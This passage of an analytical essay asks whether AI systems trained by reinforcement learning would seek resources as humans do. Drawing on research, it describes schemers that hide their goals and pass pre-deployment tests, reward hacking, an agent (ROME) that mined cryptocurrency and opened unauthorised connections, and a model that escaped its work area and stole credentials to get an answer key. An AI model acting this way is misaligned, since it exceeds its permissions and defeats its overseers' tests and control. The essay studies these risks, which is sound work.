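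The finding is evidence against the idea that everyone is born with a fixed attachment to property. The two groups are genetically much alike and share most of their culture, so something in the recent history of the Mangola camps probably caused the difference. Apicella and colleagues warn against concluding that it was trade, because people near Mangola had also met new goods and new ideas about ownership, and had watched Westerners deal with one another. An earlier study found that experienced traders of sports cards lacked the endowment effect. Long practice with markets may therefore remove an attachment that first contact with them produces.

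Evolution could still be part of the explanation. Some experiments have found an endowment effect in young American children and in capuchin monkeys, although results from great apes are mixed. Apicella and colleagues suggest that the capacity may be old and that particular surroundings bring it out, such as the token economies in which experimenters train the monkeys. They also mention that the effect may be ancient but suppressed by foraging life. Either would be a conditional disposition, which the experiment can't rule out.

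The results are evidence about how people keep possessions more than about how they acquire them. A person who refuses to trade one packet of biscuits for another has no more biscuits than before. Attachment to possessions can even make it harder to become rich, since a merchant who could not bear to sell his stock would soon go out of business.

### How much each mechanism contributes

Selection best explains many of the final goals that people acquire things to meet, such as food, sex, company and probably rank. The evidence that selection also gave people a general desire for possessions is weak. The Hadza own little, and those in isolated camps show no special attachment to what they own, though both facts could be consistent with a drive that depends on conditions. There is no good evidence for a desire specific to money.

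Planning accounts for much of what people gather and when. It explains why people who have never seen money take to it quickly, why people would not work for a withdrawn banknote, and why the Hadza near Mangola make arrows to sell. Hobbes was right that planning can lead people to gather well beyond their present needs when they have reason to feel insecure. But in the chocolate and joke experiments, people gathered too much when they had nothing to secure, and planning helped correct this.

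Learning during a person's lifetime probably explains some of this excess. The laboratory evidence for this is decent but indirect, because participants already had the tendency when the experiments began. The evidence that people come to want money for its own sake is mostly anecdotes such as Allport's, with some support from the greedy participants who said that pursuing wealth was important to them.

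Institutions, meaning rules and customs about property, sharing and trade, seem to account for most of the difference in acquisitiveness between societies, largely because they determine what a planner can gain. Accumulating knives is pointless if custom lets neighbours claim every spare one, but a person who can sell arrows to strangers has a reason to stockpile them. People who grow up with particular institutions may also learn new wants, though institutions do not supply any by themselves.

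These contributions can't be divided into percentages, because a single life may involve all of them. A young woman wants her colleagues' respect, plausibly an inherited desire. She lives in a society where money brings respect, so she plans to earn it. After thirty years she has both, but she still works on Saturdays. If any one of these conditions had been missing, she might not.

### What human history can show about an agent that did not evolve

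Pinker attributed history's despots to natural selection. Hobbes could reply that a king surrounded by rivals has reason to conquer them regardless of his hormones. We can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because every conqueror could plan and also had final goals shaped at least partly by selection. Human empires are therefore weak evidence that an artificial agent would seek power, and equally weak evidence that it would do so only if it had an evolved lust for power.

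Within a single life, people come to pursue money as hard as almost anything their ancestors pursued, although no ancestor was selected for pursuing it. An agent can therefore want a resource badly without having evolved to want it. It does need some goal that the resource serves, and in people, selection supplied many of those goals. An AI system's goals would have to come from somewhere else, such as its training or its instructions. If money or computing power served those goals, the human case gives no reason to think that lacking an evolved desire for either would stop the system from seeking it.

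Foragers show that social surroundings strongly affect acquisitiveness, even in agents with many evolved wants. The Hadza are as able to plan as New Yorkers, but they accumulate almost nothing in a society where others would claim any surplus. This is a reason for caution about predicting an agent's acquisitiveness from its intelligence alone. But the restraint depends on other people noticing a surplus, such as a second knife, and being able to insist on having it. It would fail against an agent that could hide what it had or ignore their demands.

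Selection has also given people bodily signals to stop, such as fatigue and fullness. Hsee's high earners worked until they were tired and then ate until they were full. If an artificial agent without these signals picked up a habit of accumulating, nothing in its body would interrupt it.

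## Reinforcement learning as selection on behaviours

Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when reward follows it, so it could give an artificial agent a habit of accumulating resources. Psychologists first studied this process in animals, and Skinner argued that it is a form of selection. If he was right, an AI system trained this way may have gone through something much like natural selection, even though it has no evolutionary ancestors.

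### From the law of effect to selection by consequences

In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes and put food outside. The cats could open the boxes by, for example, pulling a loop. At first a cat clawed and bit at everything until it happened to catch the loop. Over many trials it dropped the useless movements and got out sooner. The improvement was gradual, so Thorndike doubted that the cats understood how the boxes opened. His law of effect holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does.

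B. F. Skinner compared reinforcement to natural selection in *Selection by Consequences* (1981). Natural selection shapes a species over generations, reinforcement shapes an individual's behaviour during its life, and cultures keep the practices that help the group. At all three levels, variants with good consequences become more common even if nobody foresaw those consequences. Skinner added that this kind of causation occurs only in living things and in machines that living things make.

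He hoped that selection would replace explanations that appeal to purposes. But in the same year Adams and Dickinson published experiments in which rats pressed a lever less after they acquired an aversion to the food it had delivered. The rats had evidently learned from reward what the lever was for, as well as how to press it. Selection on behaviour can therefore produce something like planning as well as habits.

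### A learning rule that follows the replicator equation

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, made the comparison mathematical. A simple version of their model has one situation, which the learner faces again and again, and a probability for each behaviour it might try. When it tries a behaviour and receives a score r between 0 and 1, it updates the probabilities as follows:

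- The probability p of the behaviour it tried rises by a × r × (1 − p).
- The probability q of every other behaviour falls by a × r × q.

The step size, a, sets how much the learner changes after each trial. Suppose a is 0.1 and the learner has two behaviours. "Gather first" collects extra resources before starting the task and scores 0.80. "Go straight to the task" scores 0.78. The learner gathers first 10 percent of the time. If it gathers on the next trial, the probability of gathering rises to 17.2 percent. If it goes straight to the task, the probability falls to 9.22 percent. The learner is nine times as likely to go straight to the task, so the average probability of gathering after the trial is 10.018 percent, a tiny increase.

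In general, the average change in a behaviour's probability is a × p × (r − R). If the steps are small enough, luck largely averages out and the learner follows the replicator equation, here in its continuous form:

dp/dt = p × (r − R)

- p is the probability that the learner chooses the behaviour. In biology it would be a type's share of the population.
- r is the behaviour's average score, which takes the place of a type's growth rate.
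- R is the learner's average score over all its behaviours, counting each as often as the learner chooses it.
- dp/dt is the rate at which p changes. One unit of time is 1/a trials, or ten trials in the example.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A learner whose policy is to gather first 10 percent of the time behaves like a population in which 10 percent of individuals are gatherers. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the population-policy equivalence.

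Börgers and Sarin found that the learning model reduces to the replicator equation only under certain conditions. Otherwise, the learner also shows probability matching, a tendency to spread its choices in proportion to how often each one pays off. Large steps can also make learning depart from the equation. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare a biological model, a model of imitation and a learning algorithm that all approach the replicator equation as their steps shrink. With larger steps, the three can behave very differently, even in simple games with two players and two actions.

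### Natural and ordinary policy gradients

Modern AI systems usually don't store a probability for each behaviour. A neural network computes a number for each possible action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Policy gradient methods then adjust the network in the direction that raises its expected score. For a single repeated choice, two versions of the method change a behaviour's logit y at these rates:

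- Natural policy gradient: dy/dt = r − R
- Ordinary softmax policy gradient: dy/dt = p × (r − R)

The natural policy gradient measures step size by the change in probabilities, and the ordinary policy gradient measures it by the change in logits. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) shows that the natural version gives exactly the replicator equation. The ordinary version has an extra factor of p, the behaviour's probability, so the logit of a rare behaviour barely moves.

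In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) compared how quickly an ordinary learner and one that follows the replicator equation adapt when circumstances change. Each learner played matching pennies, in which it wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails after that. By the switch, the ordinary learner hardly ever played tails, so it was slow to take it up again. The learner that follows the replicator equation adapted much faster.

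### The arithmetic of gathering first

Under the replicator equation, the odds between two behaviours grow exponentially at a rate equal to the difference in their scores. The step-by-step version of natural policy gradient has the same effect. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the rule, which multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its value times the step size and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. "Gather first" has an advantage of 0.02 and starts at odds of 1:9. To reach 9:1, its odds must grow 81-fold:

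t = ln 81 / 0.02 ≈ 220

With a step size of 0.1, this would take about 2,200 updates. Ordinary softmax policy gradient takes about 660 units of time for the same change. The gap is much wider for a rare behaviour. If the learner gathered first only once in a thousand trials, reaching even odds would take about 345 units under the replicator equation and more than 25,000 under ordinary policy gradient.

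Now suppose the designers subtract 0.03 from the score for gathering, reducing it to 0.77. Gathering had only a small advantage, so this small penalty is enough to make it score lower than going straight to the task. After 220 units, the odds of gathering have fallen from 1:9 to 1:81.

If the charge were exactly 0.02, the behaviours would score the same and the odds would not change. A learner that had reached 9:1 before the designers added the charge would keep gathering nine times in ten, even though gathering no longer improved its score.

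Ordinary softmax policy gradient can even strengthen such a habit. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two behaviours tie for the best score and something else scores worse, the more common of the two gains on the other. Suppose the learner gathers first 45 percent of the time, goes straight to the task 5 percent of the time and idles the other 50 percent. The first two behaviours each score 0.78, and idling scores 0. By the time idling has dropped to 1 percent, the odds of gathering first against going straight to the task have risen from 9:1 to about 80:1, whereas under the replicator equation they would have stayed at 9:1.

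Real training covers many situations, and gathering may help in only some of them. Suppose it raises the score from 0.80 to 0.90 on half of the tasks and lowers it from 0.76 to 0.70 on the other half. Always gathering then averages 0.80 and never gathering averages 0.78, so a learner that treats all tasks alike will come to gather on all of them. Gathering only where it helps would average 0.83, so training favours telling the tasks apart, provided the learner sometimes does so by chance. Training discourages unneeded gathering only where it lowers the score. If gathering made no difference on the second half, a learner that gathered on every task would score as well as one that gathered only where it helped.

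### Where learning and natural selection differ

A learner's behaviours compete for probability, but "gather first" can't starve "go straight to the task" or live off it, the way the parasites in Tierra lived off their hosts, so leaving less for others is no advantage in itself. That kind of rivalry does arise when several learners train against one another, and the mathematics then changes too. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a learner can treat the other agents as a fixed part of its environment only while they are not learning.

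Reward also differs from fitness in that designers set the criteria for it, whereas nobody chooses what makes a wild squirrel fit. In this respect, training is closer to domestication. Designers can penalise gathering resources if they notice it. But they do not choose which behaviours will turn out to earn reward, and they may reward gathering unintentionally by setting tasks on which it helps.

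Finally, training assigns credit by gradient. Policy gradient methods calculate how to change each weight in the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In evolution, by contrast, mutations arise whether or not they would help, and an animal passes on useful and useless genes together. Policy gradient methods can still reinforce useless behaviour when the score doesn't show which actions helped. If the score arrives at the end of a task, the simplest methods reinforce every step that led up to it, including gathering that contributed nothing. Over many tasks these errors tend to cancel, because attempts without gathering score just as well, but in a training run of limited length, chance can still leave the habit stronger or weaker than before.

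Reinforcement learning can also spread behaviour that never affects the score, if it occurs together with behaviour that does. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" otherwise. Alice answered questions marked with one label and refused those marked with another, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on only the questions with the first label made the model answer as Alice almost always. Its accuracy on questions with the second label fell from 40 percent to zero, though they were the same kind of question and refusing them had never raised the score. The researchers had deliberately tied the two behaviours together, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

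### The behavioral selection model

The calculations treat "gather first" as one behaviour, but a system could gather first out of habit, because it wants resources for their own sake, or because it predicts that they will help with the task. If all three motives lead to the same actions in training, they get the same score, so the score gives no reason to prefer one to another.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply the idea of selection to computations inside an AI system. They call any computation that influences the system's actions a cognitive pattern. In an example they take from the AI researcher Alexander Turner, a pattern makes a robot grab trash whenever it sees some nearby. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the pattern. Researchers could in principle measure a pattern's influence by removing it and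 seeing how much the probabilities of the system's actions change.

The model's main prediction is that the patterns with most influence after training will tend to be those whose behaviour caused training to strengthen them. Mallen and Shlegeris consider a coding agent whose reward depends on how many tests its code passes and on a rating from another AI model. Very different motives could earn the maximum:

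- A reward-seeker has reward itself as a final goal.
- A schemer has some other long-term goal, such as making paperclips. It earns reward as a planned subgoal, because a high score makes developers more likely to deploy it and so give it influence.
- A mixture, which they call a kludge, contains several motives that each pay off in some situations, such as wanting to pass tests and wanting to please the model that does the rating.

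Schemers, reward-seekers and systems with a mixture of motivations could act alike in training but differently after deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris expect deployed schemers to seek power, since power is useful for almost any long-term goal. Reward-seekers would probably keep responding to whatever incentives they encountered, and the behaviour of a system with mixed motivations would depend on which motivations it had.

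A drive for resources like the one humans evolved could be one of several motives in an AI system. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a motive to gather resources in coding tasks would not earn the maximum reward on its own. An agent that only collected computing time would never write any code, so it would also need a motive to finish the task. Natural selection gave people a similar combination of motives, none of which is enough by itself for survival and reproduction.

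When several motives would earn equally high reward, other factors determine which one a system learns, and Mallen and Shlegeris list several possibilities. Language models start with patterns from human writing, much of which seems to survive later training. Networks may favour motives that are simple to represent, which could make reward-seekers and schemers more likely because one general motive covers every situation. Schemers might also be more likely because a vast number of long-term goals would lead a system to scheme. However, schemers must keep working out why reward serves their goal, and training may favour systems that skip this step.

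The behaviours a system starts with also limit what training can select. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) shows that in the simple learning model, a behaviour whose probability reaches zero never returns. Similarly, Mallen and Shlegeris argue that many language models probably finish training without learning to cheat in ways that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

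Developers add another round of selection by testing systems before deploying them. They could credibly offer a system high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, and the developers could then retrain it or not deploy it. A schemer that recognised the test would refuse so that they would deploy it. Testing could therefore remove reward-seekers but leave the more dangerous schemers, unless the schemers are bad at recognising tests or developers can inspect their reasoning.

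The model is more useful for identifying which motives could survive training than for predicting which will. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that it would help little if each change in training depended heavily on the changes before it. For example, a system that developers caught and penalised for cheating early on might never try subtler cheating that they would have missed.

### Wanting reward, or wanting what led to it

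Turner, who led the work on power-seeking and optimal policies, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning need not produce a system that wants reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for picking up trash may become disposed to pick up trash without wanting reward or even representing it.

His argument counts against one kind of dangerous AI system but not against acquisitive ones. If reward strengthens whatever came before it, and gathering resources often came before it, a system may come to want resources without wanting reward. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists this among the possible outcomes for an imagined future system that can do the work of human research engineers. Because resources are useful in many environments, training might turn gathering them from a planned subgoal into a final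 goal. Kokotajlo objects that resources are a rather specific thing to want, and that many other wants would also go along with high reward. He and two colleagues gave probabilities of 50, 80 and 50 percent that some stand-in for reward, such as resources or high numbers on a scoreboard, would feature prominently in the system's goals. Their estimates for resources alone would presumably be lower.

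A system could also keep pursuing a means after losing the goal it served. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a schemer that only ever has to earn reward in training. Its long-term goal makes no difference to its actions, so the parts of the network that represent the goal may disappear, leaving a system that seeks only reward. Similarly, if gathering resources were the right first step in every training task, a system that first gathered them for some other goal might lose that goal and keep gathering. Allport gave a similar account of a miser who became thrifty because he was poor and stayed thrifty after he no longer was.

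This does not conflict with the result that nothing removes a useless habit when scores are equal, because the score would not be what removes the goal. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a network without the unused parts would be simpler, so the goal would disappear only if training favours simplicity strongly enough. A goal that never affects behaviour is also easier to lose than a habit the system keeps using. How often trained systems lose goals this way is an empirical question.

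### Christiano on influence-seeking

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, gave an early version of the argument about schemers in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Training searches through many possible policies and keeps those that score well. Some of these policies will belong to systems that understand their situation and want influence. Such systems will do well in training, because doing well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano worried that many different goals would lead to this behaviour, while far fewer would match what the designers want. He thought one reason for reassurance was that training modifies successful policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

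In this argument, selection explains why an influence-seeking system would survive training, and planning explains why it would behave well until it could gain by behaving otherwise. The argument does not require competing organisms or an inherited desire for power. But it leaves open whether training would select influence-seeking systems over systems that sincerely try to do their jobs. If the two score the same, training does not select for one over the other.

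Mistakes in grading can break the tie. Suppose a system that does what its developers intend scores 0.78, and one that exploits grading errors scores 0.80. The gap is the same as in the gathering example, so under the replicator equation the exploiter would go from odds of 1:9 to 9:1 in about 220 units of time. Christiano, who regards an AI takeover as a serious risk, discussed this kind of pressure in the other part of his essay. He argued that training optimises for what people can measure, which may come to differ from what they want.

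A model might exploit its grader because it seeks reward, or because it has a mixture of narrow habits that involve no planning beyond the current task. Evidence that models exploit their graders therefore shows that training can favour motives the developers did not intend, but not that those motives include a desire for influence. To test for that desire, researchers would have to offer a model influence or resources that would not improve its score, and see whether it took them.

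## Whether training leaves resource-acquiring habits behind

Researchers have seldom tested whether a trained system will take resources that cannot raise its score. The clearest early test used a simple video game about keys.

### Too many keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes that contain keys and locked chests. The agent picks up a key by reaching it. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and one key is used up. The agent earns reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could never collect more keys than it could use. The researchers then put the agent, with no further training, into mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

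The agent routinely made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already owned, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and left chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues do not count the surplus keys. They show that the agent earned much less in the new mazes than in training, but the two kinds of maze may have differed in how many chests it could open.

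Collecting surplus keys lowers the value of the agent's rewards even if it opens every chest in the end, because rewards in this experiment counted for 0.1 percent less with each step of delay. If fetching four useless keys took 100 steps, opening a chest after that delay would earn about 10 percent less.

The test resembles outcome devaluation, except that the experimenters made the extra keys worthless by changing the maze. A planner that understood the rules would have stopped when it had a key for every chest. The agent may have been planning with a false belief that every key would open a chest, as every key had in training, but that would not explain why it chased keys it already had. The behaviour looks more like a habit triggered by the sight of a key, or a learned drive to have keys, and the results fit either explanation.

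Another of the paper's experiments supports this reading. In the game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right learned to run right, and it usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. The agent had one network that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, the estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. A planner would have acted on its own predictions, but this agent did not. Langosco and colleagues did not repeat this analysis for the keys, but they trained both agents by the same method.

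They suggest that the agent learned to want keys because collecting keys brings success more often than opening chests, and the two went together in training. They compare this to evolution, which left people caring more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

### What it takes to correct the habit

Training never rewarded the key-collecting agent for leaving keys behind. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the error. Adding a few mazes with surplus keys to the key collector's training might have had a similar effect, though nobody reports trying this in that experiment.

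Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that training can fail to correct an agent's behavior when such corrective cases are too rare. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average. If only 1 maze in 200 has surplus keys, an agent that mishandles all of those mazes and plays the others perfectly loses at most 0.005 on average, so training may stop with that agent. With no such mazes, as in the original experiment, even perfect training could produce an agent that collects every key. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

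The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the training mazes. The adversary searches for mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so an agent that wasted time on useless keys would soon face many mazes full of them. In theory, this rules out large errors of this kind. In experiments, existing versions of the method did better than ordinary training but still failed in some cases. The method also works only if the score is reliable in the unusual mazes and the adversary can choose those mazes.

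Training an agent on a new goal may not remove its old preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), agents learned to reach an object of one shape and colour in a maze, and most of them then learned to reach a different object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. The researchers then gave 108 such agents a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for shapes and colours that played no part in it.

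The second-stage mazes in this analysis contained only the new goal, so an agent lost nothing by still liking the old object, and under the replicator equation that preference would persist. Brown and Young also found that a feature shared by both goals became more strongly preferred and made it harder for the agent to learn to value the new feature. If gathering helped in two successive stages of training, it might similarly make it harder for the agent to learn to prefer whatever else the second stage was meant to teach. This is an extrapolation, because their objects were targets, not resources the agent could store or use.

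The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score and used the scores to predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often. They were right for about 90 percent of the pairs they had held back. Consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects look more like wants than like a memorised sequence of moves. But an agent can have consistent wants without planning, so this result does not show that the agents predicted anything.

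### When the score rewards the means

In the key experiment, the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong thing from it. Designers can also mistakenly reward a means as if it were the end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a three-state example to show how badly this can go.

Suppose an agent waits 50 steps on average for an opportunity, then spends one step on a means, worth −1 to its owners, and one step on the goal, worth 20, before waiting again. A full round takes 52 steps on average and is worth 19, or about 0.37 per step. Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the means a reward of 1 instead of −1. A full round then earns the agent 21, or about 0.40 per step, but it can earn 1 per step by staying at the means. If it maximises this reward, it will never go on to the goal, and its owners will lose 1 at every step.

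Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends has this effect in this example, provided the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. The confusion can arise when a system learns a reward function from people's choices, because people often choose things for what they lead to. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, a system may infer that she enjoys vegetables. Likewise, if a person prefers the attempt that left more money in the account because the money will be useful later, a system could learn that money is good in itself.

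This kind of acquisition would be useless to people but would still raise the system's score, so further training on that score would strengthen it, which would not happen with a mere habit. The proof covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the goal is hard to revisit and the means is easy to stay at.

### Apples, boxes and ramps

Two well-known experiments before the key game showed that learning agents can become aggressive or seize objects when doing so increases their reward. Neither tested whether the agents stopped when these behaviors no longer increased it.

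*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, describes a game in which two agents collected apples worth 1 point each. An apple grew back some time after an agent took it. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earned no points, so the only benefit was having the apples to itself while the other was gone. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples grew back slowly or where removal lasted longer. Where apples were so plentiful that one agent could not collect them all, even agents that gave future rewards more weight did not learn to attack.

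Agents with larger neural networks fired at rivals more often, apparently because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. This does not show that the agents planned their attacks. Leibo and colleagues consider their learning method a model of animal habits, and write that it covers only cooperation that arises "by habit" rather than deliberation.

The obvious test of such a habit is to train agents where apples are scarce and then move them to where apples are plentiful. Leibo and colleagues came close to this when they matched agents from scarce and plentiful settings against each other at various levels of supply, but they used the matches to measure how many apples each side got, not how often it kept firing. They also found that levels of aggression mostly persisted during training, but this doesn't show whether aggression would outlast scarcity, because the supply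 of apples stayed the same throughout each run.

Later studies use the same game with different players. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the rules the players follow, so the players' behavior need not come from habits formed in the orchard. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) uses language-model agents with written instructions and penalizes greed more heavily. An empty spot grows a new apple only if other apples still hang nearby, so an agent that strips a patch bare gets no more from it. An agent with a fixed habit of gathering would do badly there, while one that predicted this effect would leave some apples hanging.

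In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned 1 point when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and seekers got the opposite. Agents could lock an object so the other team could not move it, but they earned nothing for handling objects.

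After about 25 million rounds, the hiders began building shelters from boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, so the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could move. After 380 million rounds, the seekers had found a way to ride on top of a box into the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before they built anything.

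By the end, the hiders were taking control of more objects than they needed for a shelter. Hundreds of millions of rounds are enough for training to select such a routine without foresight, even if it looks planned, much as squirrels evolved theirs. Locking the spare boxes was also still useful, because the seekers would otherwise have used them. To find out whether it was a habit, the researchers would have had to remove the seekers and see whether the hiders still locked the boxes. They did move the agents to five other tasks, but they replaced the last layer of the network and measured how well the agents learned, so those tests were about skills and could not reveal a leftover tendency to hoard.

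### Unrequested mining during the training of ROME

In these games, researchers built the resources into the task, but an agent called ROME apparently used resources that had nothing to do with its task. ROME is a language model that writes code and operates other software over many steps. *Let It Flow* (2025), in which a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba reports how it built ROME, describes the incident in a section on safety data.

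The first sign was a set of alerts from the company's firewall. The training servers were apparently trying to reach parts of the internal network, and some of their traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The team suspected a configuration error or an outside attack. The alerts came back at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with its training records, it found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and it confirmed from the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic. The agent had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

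According to *Let It Flow*, none of this was in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks. The team infers that an agent can develop unauthorised behaviour spontaneously during reinforcement learning, and calls the events "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use. The phrase is confusing because "instrumental" implies that the mining was a means to something, which the report does not identify, while a side effect could occur even if the agent had no use for the proceeds.

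The reward system gave the agent no obvious reason to mine cryptocurrency. The team chose about 2,000 training tasks whose results it could check, and kept the test files out of the agent's reach until it had finished an attempt. Mined coins would not help a program pass its tests, and if anything, mining took processors away from training.

Reward could still have strengthened the mining by accident. The simplest version of the team's training method credits every step of a successful attempt, useful or not. The final version assigns credit to smaller stretches of work, each usually ending when the agent uses a tool, which may reduce such errors. The team does not give the scores of the episodes with mining, so readers cannot tell whether those episodes did better than the rest. The team does report that the alerts followed no clear pattern over time. If reward had been steadily strengthening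 the mining, it might have become more frequent, but the lack of a pattern is weak evidence because the team gives no counts.

The account also does not compare the agent with the same model before reinforcement learning. Before that stage, ROME had learned from a lot of code and from examples produced by other language models, so it could have picked up the behaviour by imitation. Comparing earlier and later versions on the same tasks would show whether reinforcement learning made mining more common.

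Press accounts that say ROME mined cryptocurrency because it wanted money, or wanted to pay for its own survival, add a motive for which the team's report offers no evidence. The report does not describe the agent spending the proceeds, protecting them or explaining what they were for. The incident is good evidence that an agent can take computing power it was not given for mining, but it remains unknown whether the agent did so from habit, as part of a plan or by imitation. An experimenter could learn more by making it impossible to profit from mining, telling the agent so, and seeing whether it still tried to mine.

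### After a model has learned to cheat

A model could also learn a tendency more general than seeking one resource. If training rewards it for exploiting flaws in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking, it may become willing to take whatever helps it score highly on other tasks.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that after models learned to cheat on coding tasks, they also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four models that anyone can download. In one version, they described possible cheats in the instructions and told the models not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents about the cheats.

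All four models learned to cheat in most runs of the first version. In the second version, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The wider effects were much less consistent. The Olmo models that had learned from documents behaved badly between 5.7 and 12.8 percent of the time across a set of tests. Most of the increase came from a single test in which a model could blame a colleague, where the rate reached 65 percent in the worst run. The comparison is less clear for the smaller Olmo model, because a version trained without a chance to cheat also got slightly worse. In two of the four models, the documents alone raised the rate of bad behaviour before any reinforcement learning.

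These results show that the effects of learned cheating can spread to other behavior, at least in some models. They provide little evidence about acquisitiveness, because the tests with the largest effects, shifting blame and disrupting a monitor, do not involve gathering resources.

An experiment at Anthropic bears more directly on the question. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments known to have exploitable flaws. In simulated security tests, the model then broke out of its assigned work area, took login credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, it never carried out unauthorised attacks in these tests.

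Credentials and access to other machines are resources, and the model sought more of them than it had permission to use. But it did not seem to pursue them for their own sake. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. In tests without a clear grader, or where misbehaviour would not have raised the score, it appeared to behave well. Qi and colleagues also found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode.

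Unlike the key collector, which kept gathering keys when more could not help it, this model seems to have sought access only when access could raise its score. Its acquisitiveness depended on context, as one would expect of a planned subgoal. It also pursued the answer key through long sequences of actions in simulations unlike ordinary coding tasks. The evidence for planning would be stronger if the researchers had put the same credentials within reach in two versions of one task and made them useful for the score in only one. The tests with and without a grader may have differed in other ways. For instance, the model could have learned a broad habit of breaking rules whenever a task looks like a graded puzzle.

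Even if such a model plans, its final goal may be hard to identify. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as behaviour in which a model represents its grader and adjusts to what it believes the grader rewards. This covers both the reward-seekers that Mallen and Shlegeris describe and schemers, which seek reward only to serve another goal. Several recent models reason about their graders during training without special prompting, but either kind of model might do so. The lack of longer-term reward-seeking in Anthropic's model suggests that it is not a schemer, although a model hiding a longer-term aim might also have looked harmless.

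In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent moved around a grid towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the grid contained a key that served no purpose, 75 percent of the agent's non-optimal moves still went towards the key. In an open grid, perhaps half of all random moves would bring an agent closer to a given square, so the pull seems real but moderate, and the agent did not always take the key. It is unclear whether the pull came from reward, as it did in the maze with the chests, or from training text, which includes many stories and game guides in which a key lying on the floor turns out to be important.

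## Resource-seeking in language models: plan, habit or imitation

A language model could become acquisitive by imitation, reproducing behaviour because people or characters in its training text often behave that way. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. People who save, haggle, seek promotion and stock up before storms appear throughout that collection, and a model that predicts it well has learned what such people tend to do next. The model could therefore act acquisitively without having evolved or having worked out for itself that money is useful.

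Some object that AI will lack a hunger for power because it did not evolve, but language models learn from text written by people, who did. Heylighen accepts that the models absorb human values from text, but thinks they have no motive to compete for resources because their goals come from users' prompts. These claims are hard to reconcile. If a model can pick up people's regard for honesty from their writing, it can presumably pick up their regard for money too, and a prompt that calls for a shrewd businessman could bring it out.

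### The role-play reading

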